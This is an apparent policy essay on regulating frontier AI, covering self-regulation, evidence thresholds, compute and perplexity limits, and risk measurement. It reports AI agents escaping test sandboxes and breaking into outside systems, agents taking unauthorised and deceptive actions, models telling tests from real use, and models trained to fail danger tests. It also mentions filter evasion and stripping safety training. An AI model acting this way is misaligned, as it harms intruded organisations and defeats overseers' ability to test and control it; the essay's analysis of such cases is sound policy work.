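Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on a threat from government or campaigners, use impartial checks, and have a forum for revising the rules. Two more factors in Rees's nuclear case were a small membership and a shared reputation. King and Lenox also note that nuclear utilities hardly competed with each other, a difference that matters a great deal for AI.

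| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2005 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | 26 utilities by 2011 | About 180 member firms, with many more outside | Six in the White House accord, with serious rivals outside it |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Inspection | Peers visit and grade every site | Self-assessment, with optional peer review from 1996 | Company-chosen auditors due by 31 December |
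| Credible regulator | Can close a plant | Enforced pollution and safety law, but not the codes | EU can fine and restrict; no comprehensive US statute |
| Little competition | Yes | No | No |

The number of firms is the easiest condition for AI to meet within the United States. But the accord doesn't cover DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and no American industry body could expel them.

Polls showed that most people saw chemical companies as one industry, but this shared reputation was not enough to make Responsible Care work. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by improving public perception instead of the companies' conduct. That was harder for nuclear operators, since a serious accident anywhere could have led the government to close everyone's plants. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage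 the whole AI industry in a similar way. AI executives seem to worry about this too, since the accord was signed soon after several companies disclosed that their models had escaped test environments. But AI developers have different products, so they can blame an accident on a careless rival more easily than operators of similar reactors can.

Peer inspection would be awkward for AI companies. An engineer visiting another utility's plant could learn little that would help their employer win its customers, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a lot about its next model. AI companies would therefore need inspectors from outside the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI already let in some outside inspectors, but nobody yet inspects all six signatories on one scale and reads the grades to their chief executives.

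Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could supply some of the discipline. He proposes a legal requirement to encourage a few major developers to form a specialised mutual insurer for catastrophic risks, and he doubts that one will appear otherwise. The nuclear precedent only partly supports his proposal. The insurer that used INPO's grades covered damage to the utilities' own plants, which gave operators an obvious reason to listen, but a developer whose model helped cause an epidemic might lose no property.

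INPO needed the NRC to step in at Peach Bottom, and the brokers' association in the earlier model was strict only when the government might intervene. AI has a credible regulator in Europe, at least on paper, but no such regulator backs the White House accord.

The lack of competition may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies for INPO's first two decades, and state regulators usually let them recover reasonable safety costs from their customers. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs lost money, but it didn't lose its customers to a careless neighbour. In the earlier two-firm example, taking care is the better choice even without a fine if the careful firm loses less than 1 to its rival, and nuclear operators were probably close to that. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers and can lose them within weeks. Congress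 can't sensibly give OpenAI and Anthropic separate territories, so it would have to protect careful companies another way, most obviously by requiring all their competitors to take the same precautions.

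## How much evidence should be needed before a limit is imposed

When a rule binds every developer, any mistake in it affects them all, so it matters how sure legislators are before they pass it. Californians debated this publicly in 2024 over a bill called SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to plan, test and report on their safeguards against catastrophic harm, and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

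### The demand for strong evidence

While Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, seventeen researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). Its first author, Rishi Bommasani, later helped to write the California report on frontier AI. The researchers argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard", but they did not say how high. They thought a major law could do more harm than good if legislators passed it without clearly understanding the risk. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools like search engines. The developer in the pathogen example measured this when it compared its volunteers with a group using a search engine.

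Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and evidence was only one of his reasons. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill picked out models by their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used for something risky. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and insisted that any Californian rule be "based on empirical evidence and science", though he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He offered no evidence for his warning about small models, which was as much a forecast as the danger the bill addressed. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a California State Senate press release that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill had no empirical basis.

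Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes their reason: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should not act on such speculative estimates.

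### Why the evidence may be skewed

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they think the existing evidence tends to make AI look safer than it is. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but subtler biases in what it associates with that group often survive the training. And there is no data on accidents that haven't happened yet. Casper and colleagues recall the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times and broke apart after its tenth launch, in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, at the 95% confidence level, so they were weak evidence that the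 shuttle was safe. Engineers had warned against the tenth launch, and some said afterwards that managers had expected them to prove it was unsafe, so in that case the burden of proof did more harm than any lack of evidence.

Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of who pays for the research. They point out that five of the seventeen people behind the 2024 statement had company ties that it didn't list, among them a vice president at Meta. Cigarette makers and oil companies had called for more research as a way to delay rules. Both facts are good reasons to read such statements carefully, but neither refutes them, since people can also ask for evidence because they want it.

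The evidence can also be skewed toward overstating the risk. Only tests in which a model misbehaves get headlines, and groups that raise money to study catastrophes have some reason to find signs of them. Casper and colleagues pay much less attention to this bias than to the opposite one.

### Rules on process and rules on substance

Waiting won't produce the missing evidence if it is in companies' files. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because people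 learn more from required reports on a risk when they know less about it.

They list 15 measures of this sort, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, records of computing power, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in full and five in part, while Britain had only one, its AI Security Institute. None of the 15 would stop a developer from releasing the pathogen model, but several could bring the memo to an official's attention.

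A duty to document risks would also change what companies write down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning engineers not to describe a design's dangers in an email, because an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. If documentation is optional, a cautious company might prefer that nobody write a memo about pathogen risks.

The two sides disagree very little about process. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency requirements would help and suggested a registry of capable models. By July 2025, all seventeen of them, including Narayanan, had joined three others in urging policymakers to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also acknowledged that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and this time they listed their company ties. A year after vetoing the earlier bill, Newsom signed SB 53,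 which kept much of the reporting and the whistleblower protection from that bill but dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

The agreement is only partial, because a process rule can work as a limit. If a developer must have an independent assessor examine a model before releasing it, and only three firms are qualified, the release is delayed until one of them is available. Casper and colleagues say the worst result of a registration rule is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is believable for registration but not for independent assessment of every frontier model, which takes skilled people and time.

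They also consider the complaint that process rules are a slippery slope to substantive ones. They answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence is supposed to do. I find it hard to see how a supporter of evidence-based policy could disagree.

 

What the distinction can't supply is the point at which the evidence justifies a substantive limit.

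### The evidence dilemma in numbers

In their survey, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma." AI changes faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about its effects. A government that acts early may therefore entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. People on both sides of the dispute contributed to the survey, with Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor in the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. Their collaboration was probably easier because the survey makes no policy recommendations.

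How strong the evidence has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a limit costs $5 billion and halves the chance of a harm that would cost $500 billion. If the chance without the limit is *p*, the limit saves an average of ½ × *p* × $500 billion, or *p* × $250 billion. That exceeds the limit's cost when *p* is above 2%, so legislators don't need to show that the harm is likely. At 3%, the limit is worth imposing, even though the harm probably wouldn't have happened without it and critics would probably call it a false alarm.

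The 2% threshold applies if both the damage and the limit end within a year. If the damage is instead permanent and costs $500 billion every year, the losses are worth about $10 trillion today at a 5% interest rate, and the limit is worth imposing if the chance of damage is above 0.1%. But rules can also be hard to reverse. If legislators can never repeal the limit, and it keeps costing $5 billion a year after the danger has passed, its total cost is about $100 billion at the same interest rate. The limit is then worth imposing against damage that society can repair within a year only if the chance of that damage is above 40%.

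| Chance above which the limit pays | Limit ends after a year | Limit is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Damage ends after a year | 2% | 40% |
| Damage is permanent | 0.1% | 2% |

Bommasani and colleagues are therefore right to want stronger evidence for policies that are hard to undo, and people who worry about irreversible harm are right to act on weaker evidence. If the damage and the limit are both permanent, the two effects cancel. Legislators can't do much about how long the damage would last, but they can give the limit an expiry date, which lowers the amount of evidence they need. Permanent damage still doesn't justify every precaution. The 1 in 10,000 chance in the pathogen example would still be ten times too small to justify spending $5 billion.

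Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody knows *p*, but a legislator who rejects the limit for lack of evidence is also guessing, by acting as though *p* were below 2%. Their objection is stronger when the threshold is as low as 0.1%. Almost anyone can describe a disaster that seems to have a 0.1% chance, and no amount of past data could show that the real figure is 0.01%. A government that acted on every such story would restrict nearly everything.

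Laws also take time to pass and come into force. Suppose the danger recurs every year, and the chance of the original $500 billion harm is 0.5% this year and doubles annually. A limit costing $5 billion a year breaks even in the third year, when the chance reaches 2%. If legislators wait until then and the law takes two years to come into force, it starts in the fifth year, when the chance is already 8%. In the fourth year alone, a limit would have saved $10 billion on average at a cost of $5 billion. To have the limit ready by the third year, legislators would have to act now, when the chance is 0.5%. If the studies they rely on describe last year's models, they would have to act on a finding of 0.25%.

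They may be wrong about the doubling, of course. If the chance stays at 0.5%, the early law loses $3.75 billion a year.

Legislators can reduce both losses by passing the limit early and having it take effect only when a specified result appears. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2024, a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses in advance. People who disagree about what AI will be able to do could still agree on how to respond to a particular finding. For the pathogen model, the trigger might be that untrained volunteers beat the search-engine group by a stated margin. Casper and colleagues called the milestones that included this blueprint "unworkably vague", and a trigger must be much more precise than anything in the 2024 statement. A trigger also removes only the delay in legislating, since somebody still has to run the test and report the result.

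### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of early action expect it to produce many rules against dangers that don't exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, reviews 88 cases that people had described as false alarms. The count comes from an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). A case qualified as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the activity did not pose it.

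Of the 88 cases reviewed, four were judged to be false alarms that led to unnecessary precautions. In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin as a suspected cause of cancer. The other two were the slow American approval of food irradiation and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The rest included scares that no regulator had acted on, such as the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism.

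Hansen and Tickner took their 88 cases from critics' complaints, most of them in a handful of publications, and not from a sample of precautionary rules. Their list doesn't show how many such rules there were or how many proved unnecessary, so four out of 88, or about 5%, can't be read as an error rate.

Hansen and Tickner's definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because it requires strong evidence that something is harmless. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer. If half of the roughly 29 unsettled cases met the definition, the count of false alarms would rise from four to about 18. Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) accused the original study of using "questionable criteria" to label highly uncertain risks as real.

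The count also doesn't measure whether a rule is proportionate to the risk. A rule against a real danger is never a false alarm by this definition, even if the danger has only a 0.1% chance of occurring. But it would be a bad rule if its benefits outweighed its burdens only when that chance was at least 2%. Much of the criticism of slow drug approval is about proportion, since nobody thinks that drugs carry no risks.

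The agency's experience in preparing an earlier volume on warnings that governments had ignored also supports Hansen and Tickner. The volume's editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable example emerged. Well-documented false alarms seem to be scarce, though it is unclear from their number whether regulators rarely overreact or overreaction is just very hard to prove.

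### What happened in 2026

Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found it uneven. It was solid for AI-made media and computer security weaknesses, while the evidence on dangers that depend on future abilities came from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They judged that AI systems at the time could not escape human control in a way that left people no clear path to regaining it.

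Nothing that bad has happened since, but the evidence about AI agents changed within months. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were its own models, which had got out of a cybersecurity test environment designed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". One of OpenAI's teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not see the significance. OpenAI published a long technical report in August, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed some matters.

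OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. The company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, the first in April. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic has since reported a fourth case.

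The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. An inspector who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The case strongly supports Casper and colleagues, because the evidence was in the records for up to three months and the company looked for it only after a rival's accident. A legal duty to monitor such tests and report intrusions might well have revealed it sooner.

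More cases came to light in August. The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in its own tests, some involving deception (Jungco, 2026, *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests*). OpenAI disclosed two more escapes the same day (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

People disagree about what these incidents mean. Anthropic thinks its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. Staff had told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. The models were running without the safeguards that protect released products, so the incidents are weak evidence about what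 customers' agents will do. But an outside organisation suffers the same intrusion whether the cause is a careless set-up or a badly trained model.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* sensibly argues that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". Ziosi and colleagues likewise wrote in November that risks once thought hypothetical had become "serious, documented concerns". That is true of agents that break into computer systems, but not of mass casualties. Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and no incident in 2026 provided direct evidence that they would.

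The evidence now differs so much between risks that a single standard for all of AI makes little sense. A rule requiring developers to seal and monitor the environments where they test capable agents should satisfy even Bommasani and colleagues. The harm it addresses has already happened to several organisations, it would almost certainly cost far less than $5 billion, and legislators could easily repeal it. A ban on releasing models that pass a biology threshold is much harder to justify on evidence alone, because nobody has yet observed the harm it is meant to prevent. Its supporters have to argue that permanent damage justifies acting on a small chance, and they need some way to tell whether that chance is nearer to 1% or 0.01%.

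## Whether AI risk can be measured well enough to set a limit

In some industries, regulators routinely set limits to guard against small chances of harm. For a food additive, toxicologists look for the largest daily dose that does animals no visible harm, say 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals tested, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The limit is then 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, or 6 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. This works because inspectors can measure the dose, experiments have linked the dose to the harm, and dividing by 100 leaves room for error.

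A limit on AI also needs a measurable quantity that is linked to harm. Legislators and developers have mostly considered the computing power used in training, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the estimated probability of harm. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure but the least closely linked to harm. Legislators most want to know the probability of harm, but nobody can measure it directly.

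### Computing power

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. The six is there because each token takes about six operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the 10^25 above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10^25, and the developer must then assess the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents, among other duties.

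A compute threshold uses training compute as a proxy for a model's general ability, and general ability as a proxy for its ability to do harm. Both proxies are rough, and the EU's rules allow for that. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below it.

The link between computing power and ability also weakens over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, four years after a model was trained with 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with 1.6 × 10^23, far below the threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) concludes that training compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling" when a regulator decides how strictly to treat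 a model. A large training run would be enough to bring a model under scrutiny, but regulators could also scrutinize models trained with less.

A developer can also get more out of a model after training. Suppose a model solves a hard problem only 5% of the time, but a program can check its answers. Someone who runs the model 60 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one right answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that might take 10^26 operations of training if the model answers once, but only 10^24 if it can produce many answers or reason at length. The EU threshold counts fine-tuning before release, but not the computing power used to run the model. The 10^26 reporting threshold in an American executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 didn't count that computing power either.

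### Test results

A capability threshold is a test result that requires the developer to add safeguards or withhold the model. In the pathogen example, the test measured how well volunteers planned harmless experiments, and the result served as a proxy for what an untrained person with bad intentions could do with dangerous ones.

Such trials give imprecise results. Suppose 4 of 20 volunteers succeed with a search engine and 9 of 20 succeed with the model. The model seems to raise the success rate by 25 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 28 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to more than 50 points. With 200 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the range narrows to between 16 and 34 points. If the law forbids releasing a model that adds more than 20 points, neither the developer nor the regulator can show from even the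 larger trial whether the model is over the limit.

The result also depends on the instructions, tools and time that testers give the model, so a poor result doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps. A legal limit would have to specify how much computing power testers must allow, because otherwise a developer could give a model one minute to reason during testing and an hour once it is on sale.

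Developers usually want high test scores, and some have been suspected of training on the questions, but they want low scores on tests that determine whether a model crosses a danger threshold. A developer could train a model to fail the questions in a biology test while leaving most of its knowledge of biology intact, and an examiner who used only those questions would not notice.

Publishing a model's weights creates another problem, because other people can then change the model after the test. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with public weights, for less than $200 of computing power. A test of the original model therefore shows little about the modified versions people may use. Examiners can partly deal with this by trying to remove the safeguards themselves before testing, but they can't anticipate every later modification.

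Models can also become too capable for a test to be informative, as Anthropic's models have for most of its quick biology tests. The developer then needs a harder test, which is usually slower.

### The numbers in aviation and nuclear power

A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself. For example, it might require that the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. Aviation and nuclear power have had targets like this for decades.

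Under American and European guidance for airliners, any system failure that would be catastrophic should have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers derived this figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. A new design should therefore have no more than one accident caused by system failure per ten million hours. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

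In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a safety goal relative to other risks that people face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal limits the added risk to about 1 in 2 million a year. Nobody could check that by counting deaths near reactors, so the commission also uses a more practical limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of serious damage to the core. A plant doesn't break the law merely by missing these goals, which the commission uses to help decide how strict its detailed rules should be.

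Analysts check a design against such a target by estimating its accident rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two backup pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together once in a million attempts, so the plant loses its power and both pumps once in ten million years. But suppose 5% of pump failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood. Then both pumps fail about once in 20,000 attempts, and the accident happens about once in 200,000 years, 50 times as often.

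Something like this happened at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami flooded backup generators and three reactors melted down. With Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, that made at least five power reactors with severe core damage in about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 2,900. This rate is more than three times the American goal, but it is fairly weak evidence against the American estimates, since four of the five reactors were in other countries and one tsunami accounts for three of them. Fukushima does show how much a risk estimate depends on whether the people making it considered events such as floods.

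### What AI lacks

The table compares the information that goes into these estimates with what exists for frontier AI.

| Input | Aircraft and reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates of parts | Service records and repeated tests | Almost none, because a neural network has no separate parts that wear out |
| Events that start an accident | Records of power cuts, storms and broken pipes | Company logs show some attempts at misuse, but nobody knows how many people would try to make a pathogen |
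| Independence of safeguards | Engineers can separate pumps and cables | One trick may defeat several safeguards |
| Accident history | Decades of records | Some intrusions by AI agents, but no catastrophe |

Filters that block dangerous requests are AI's closest equivalent to backup pumps. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in 100 and fail independently, one in 10,000 gets past both. But wording that gets past one filter may well get past the other. Unlike pumps, filters also face opponents who keep trying. Even if the filters fail independently, someone who tries 10,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one past both.

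Aviation has a similar difficulty with ordinary software. The sensors on the 737 MAX had a failure rate, but MCAS, the flight-control software, pushed the nose down because Boeing had designed it to respond that way to a high reading. A failure rate for the software as a part would not have predicted this. Aviation software standards therefore require more thorough development and checking where an error would be more dangerous, rather than relying on a numerical probability of design errors. This is an argument for AI rules on how developers build and test models, since even aviation's numerical safety limit doesn't cover design mistakes.

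An analyst could still estimate the annual risk from the pathogen model by multiplying five guesses: how many people would try to make a pathogen, how likely each is to get past the safeguards, how likely the model's help is to make the difference, how likely the pathogen is to spread, and how many people it would kill. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of 12 in either direction. For an outbreak of a fixed size whose probability is uncertain by that much, a central estimate of 1 in 1,000 would be compatible with anything from 1 in 80 to 1 in 12,000.

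Multiplying five guesses together also makes the estimate easy to manipulate. A developer could lower each guess by a third without any of them looking dishonest, and the result would be nearly eight times lower. A regulator can usefully ask for the calculation and argue about each step, but it shouldn't treat the final figure as a measurement.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Testers would not need failure rates for a model's parts if they could run the whole model often enough. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So testers who see no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

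Three hundred trials without a failure show that a model fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes 30,000 such trials. At a million uses a day, that rate still allows up to 100 failures a day. This may be acceptable if a failure means a rude answer, but not if it means a working recipe for a pathogen.

A program can put 30,000 questions to a model cheaply, but running 30,000 trials with volunteers is impractical. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000. To show that an aircraft system fails no more than once in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. Engineers therefore estimate the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts.

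The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers run 30,000 trials by writing 300 scenarios and wording each one 100 ways. A model that handles one wording safely will often handle the others safely too. If it always does, the testers learn no more than they would from 300 trials, and can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from someone trying to get around the safeguards, and 5% of those attempts succeed. At a million requests a day, that makes 50 failures daily. Testers who write only ordinary requests could run 30 million trials without seeing one of these failures. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

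A developer can also choose which results to report. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the developer runs 14 versions of the test, it has an even chance of getting at least one result with no failures. A rule that relies on failure-free results therefore has to make developers register each test before they run it and report all the results, whoever does the testing.

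### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't depend on any particular test of danger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own scores, even though they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

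In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it wasn't trained on. Researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms of those probabilities, and reverse the sign. The result, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is lower when the model predicts better.

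The scores in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical probability the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
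| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Perplexity has advantages over training compute. A developer that trains more efficiently gets a lower perplexity score even if it uses no more computing power. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

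Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted the limits to change over time, and developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman wanted AI labs to agree on the limits. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but the two principles include no numerical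 limit and no way to enforce one.

The bigger problem is that the link between score and harm is unknown. The additive limit worked because toxicologists knew what happened to animals at each dose. But Pachocki wrote of the 0.68–0.70 range, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be." *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

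### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and praised perplexity as a research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan said that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A minimum permitted loss, lowered over time, would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

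Other evidence supports this objection. Mowshowitz notes that, on OpenAI's published scores, GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4's, though it came out nearly three years later. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of Epoch's capability index nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

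Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws relied too heavily on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to better models. But pretraining has since begun to matter more again. Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, so a limit on pretraining would now restrict developers far more than it would have in 2024.

How much a cap would slow the leading companies is uncertain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still gained ability 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take almost two years. Ivanov isn't sure it would. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their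 models, so the slowdown could well be smaller.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the score worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a token that sometimes appears. An auditor would catch that trick immediately, but catching subtler ones might require reading the training code and data, and perhaps training the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

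Scores can mislead even when developers report them honestly. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the score per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the page into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, they score 0.80 and 0.625. The second seems to have passed Pachocki's range, while the first is far from it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference if both models are scored on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily supply a shared set of texts.

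Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a perplexity limit could slow progress and still make each new model more dangerous.

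A limit would also let companies keep inventing better training methods that they weren't yet allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal these methods, or that a company could use them all at once if it broke the limit or the limit were relaxed. They still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but would prefer one that also restricted the search for better methods.

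Kaplan wants developers to track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for measurements beyond loss and had named progress outside pretraining as a problem, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Kaplan's additional measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but they have the same difficulties as capability tests. For example, if an AI company reported that its researchers work twice as fast with AI, outsiders would find that harder to check than a loss score.

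### Which limits the evidence could support

Regulators can use a training-compute threshold to decide which models developers must test and report. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary work, and officials can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it. But training compute doesn't measure danger well enough to justify a ban on larger models, because the same amount of compute produces very different abilities from one year to the next.

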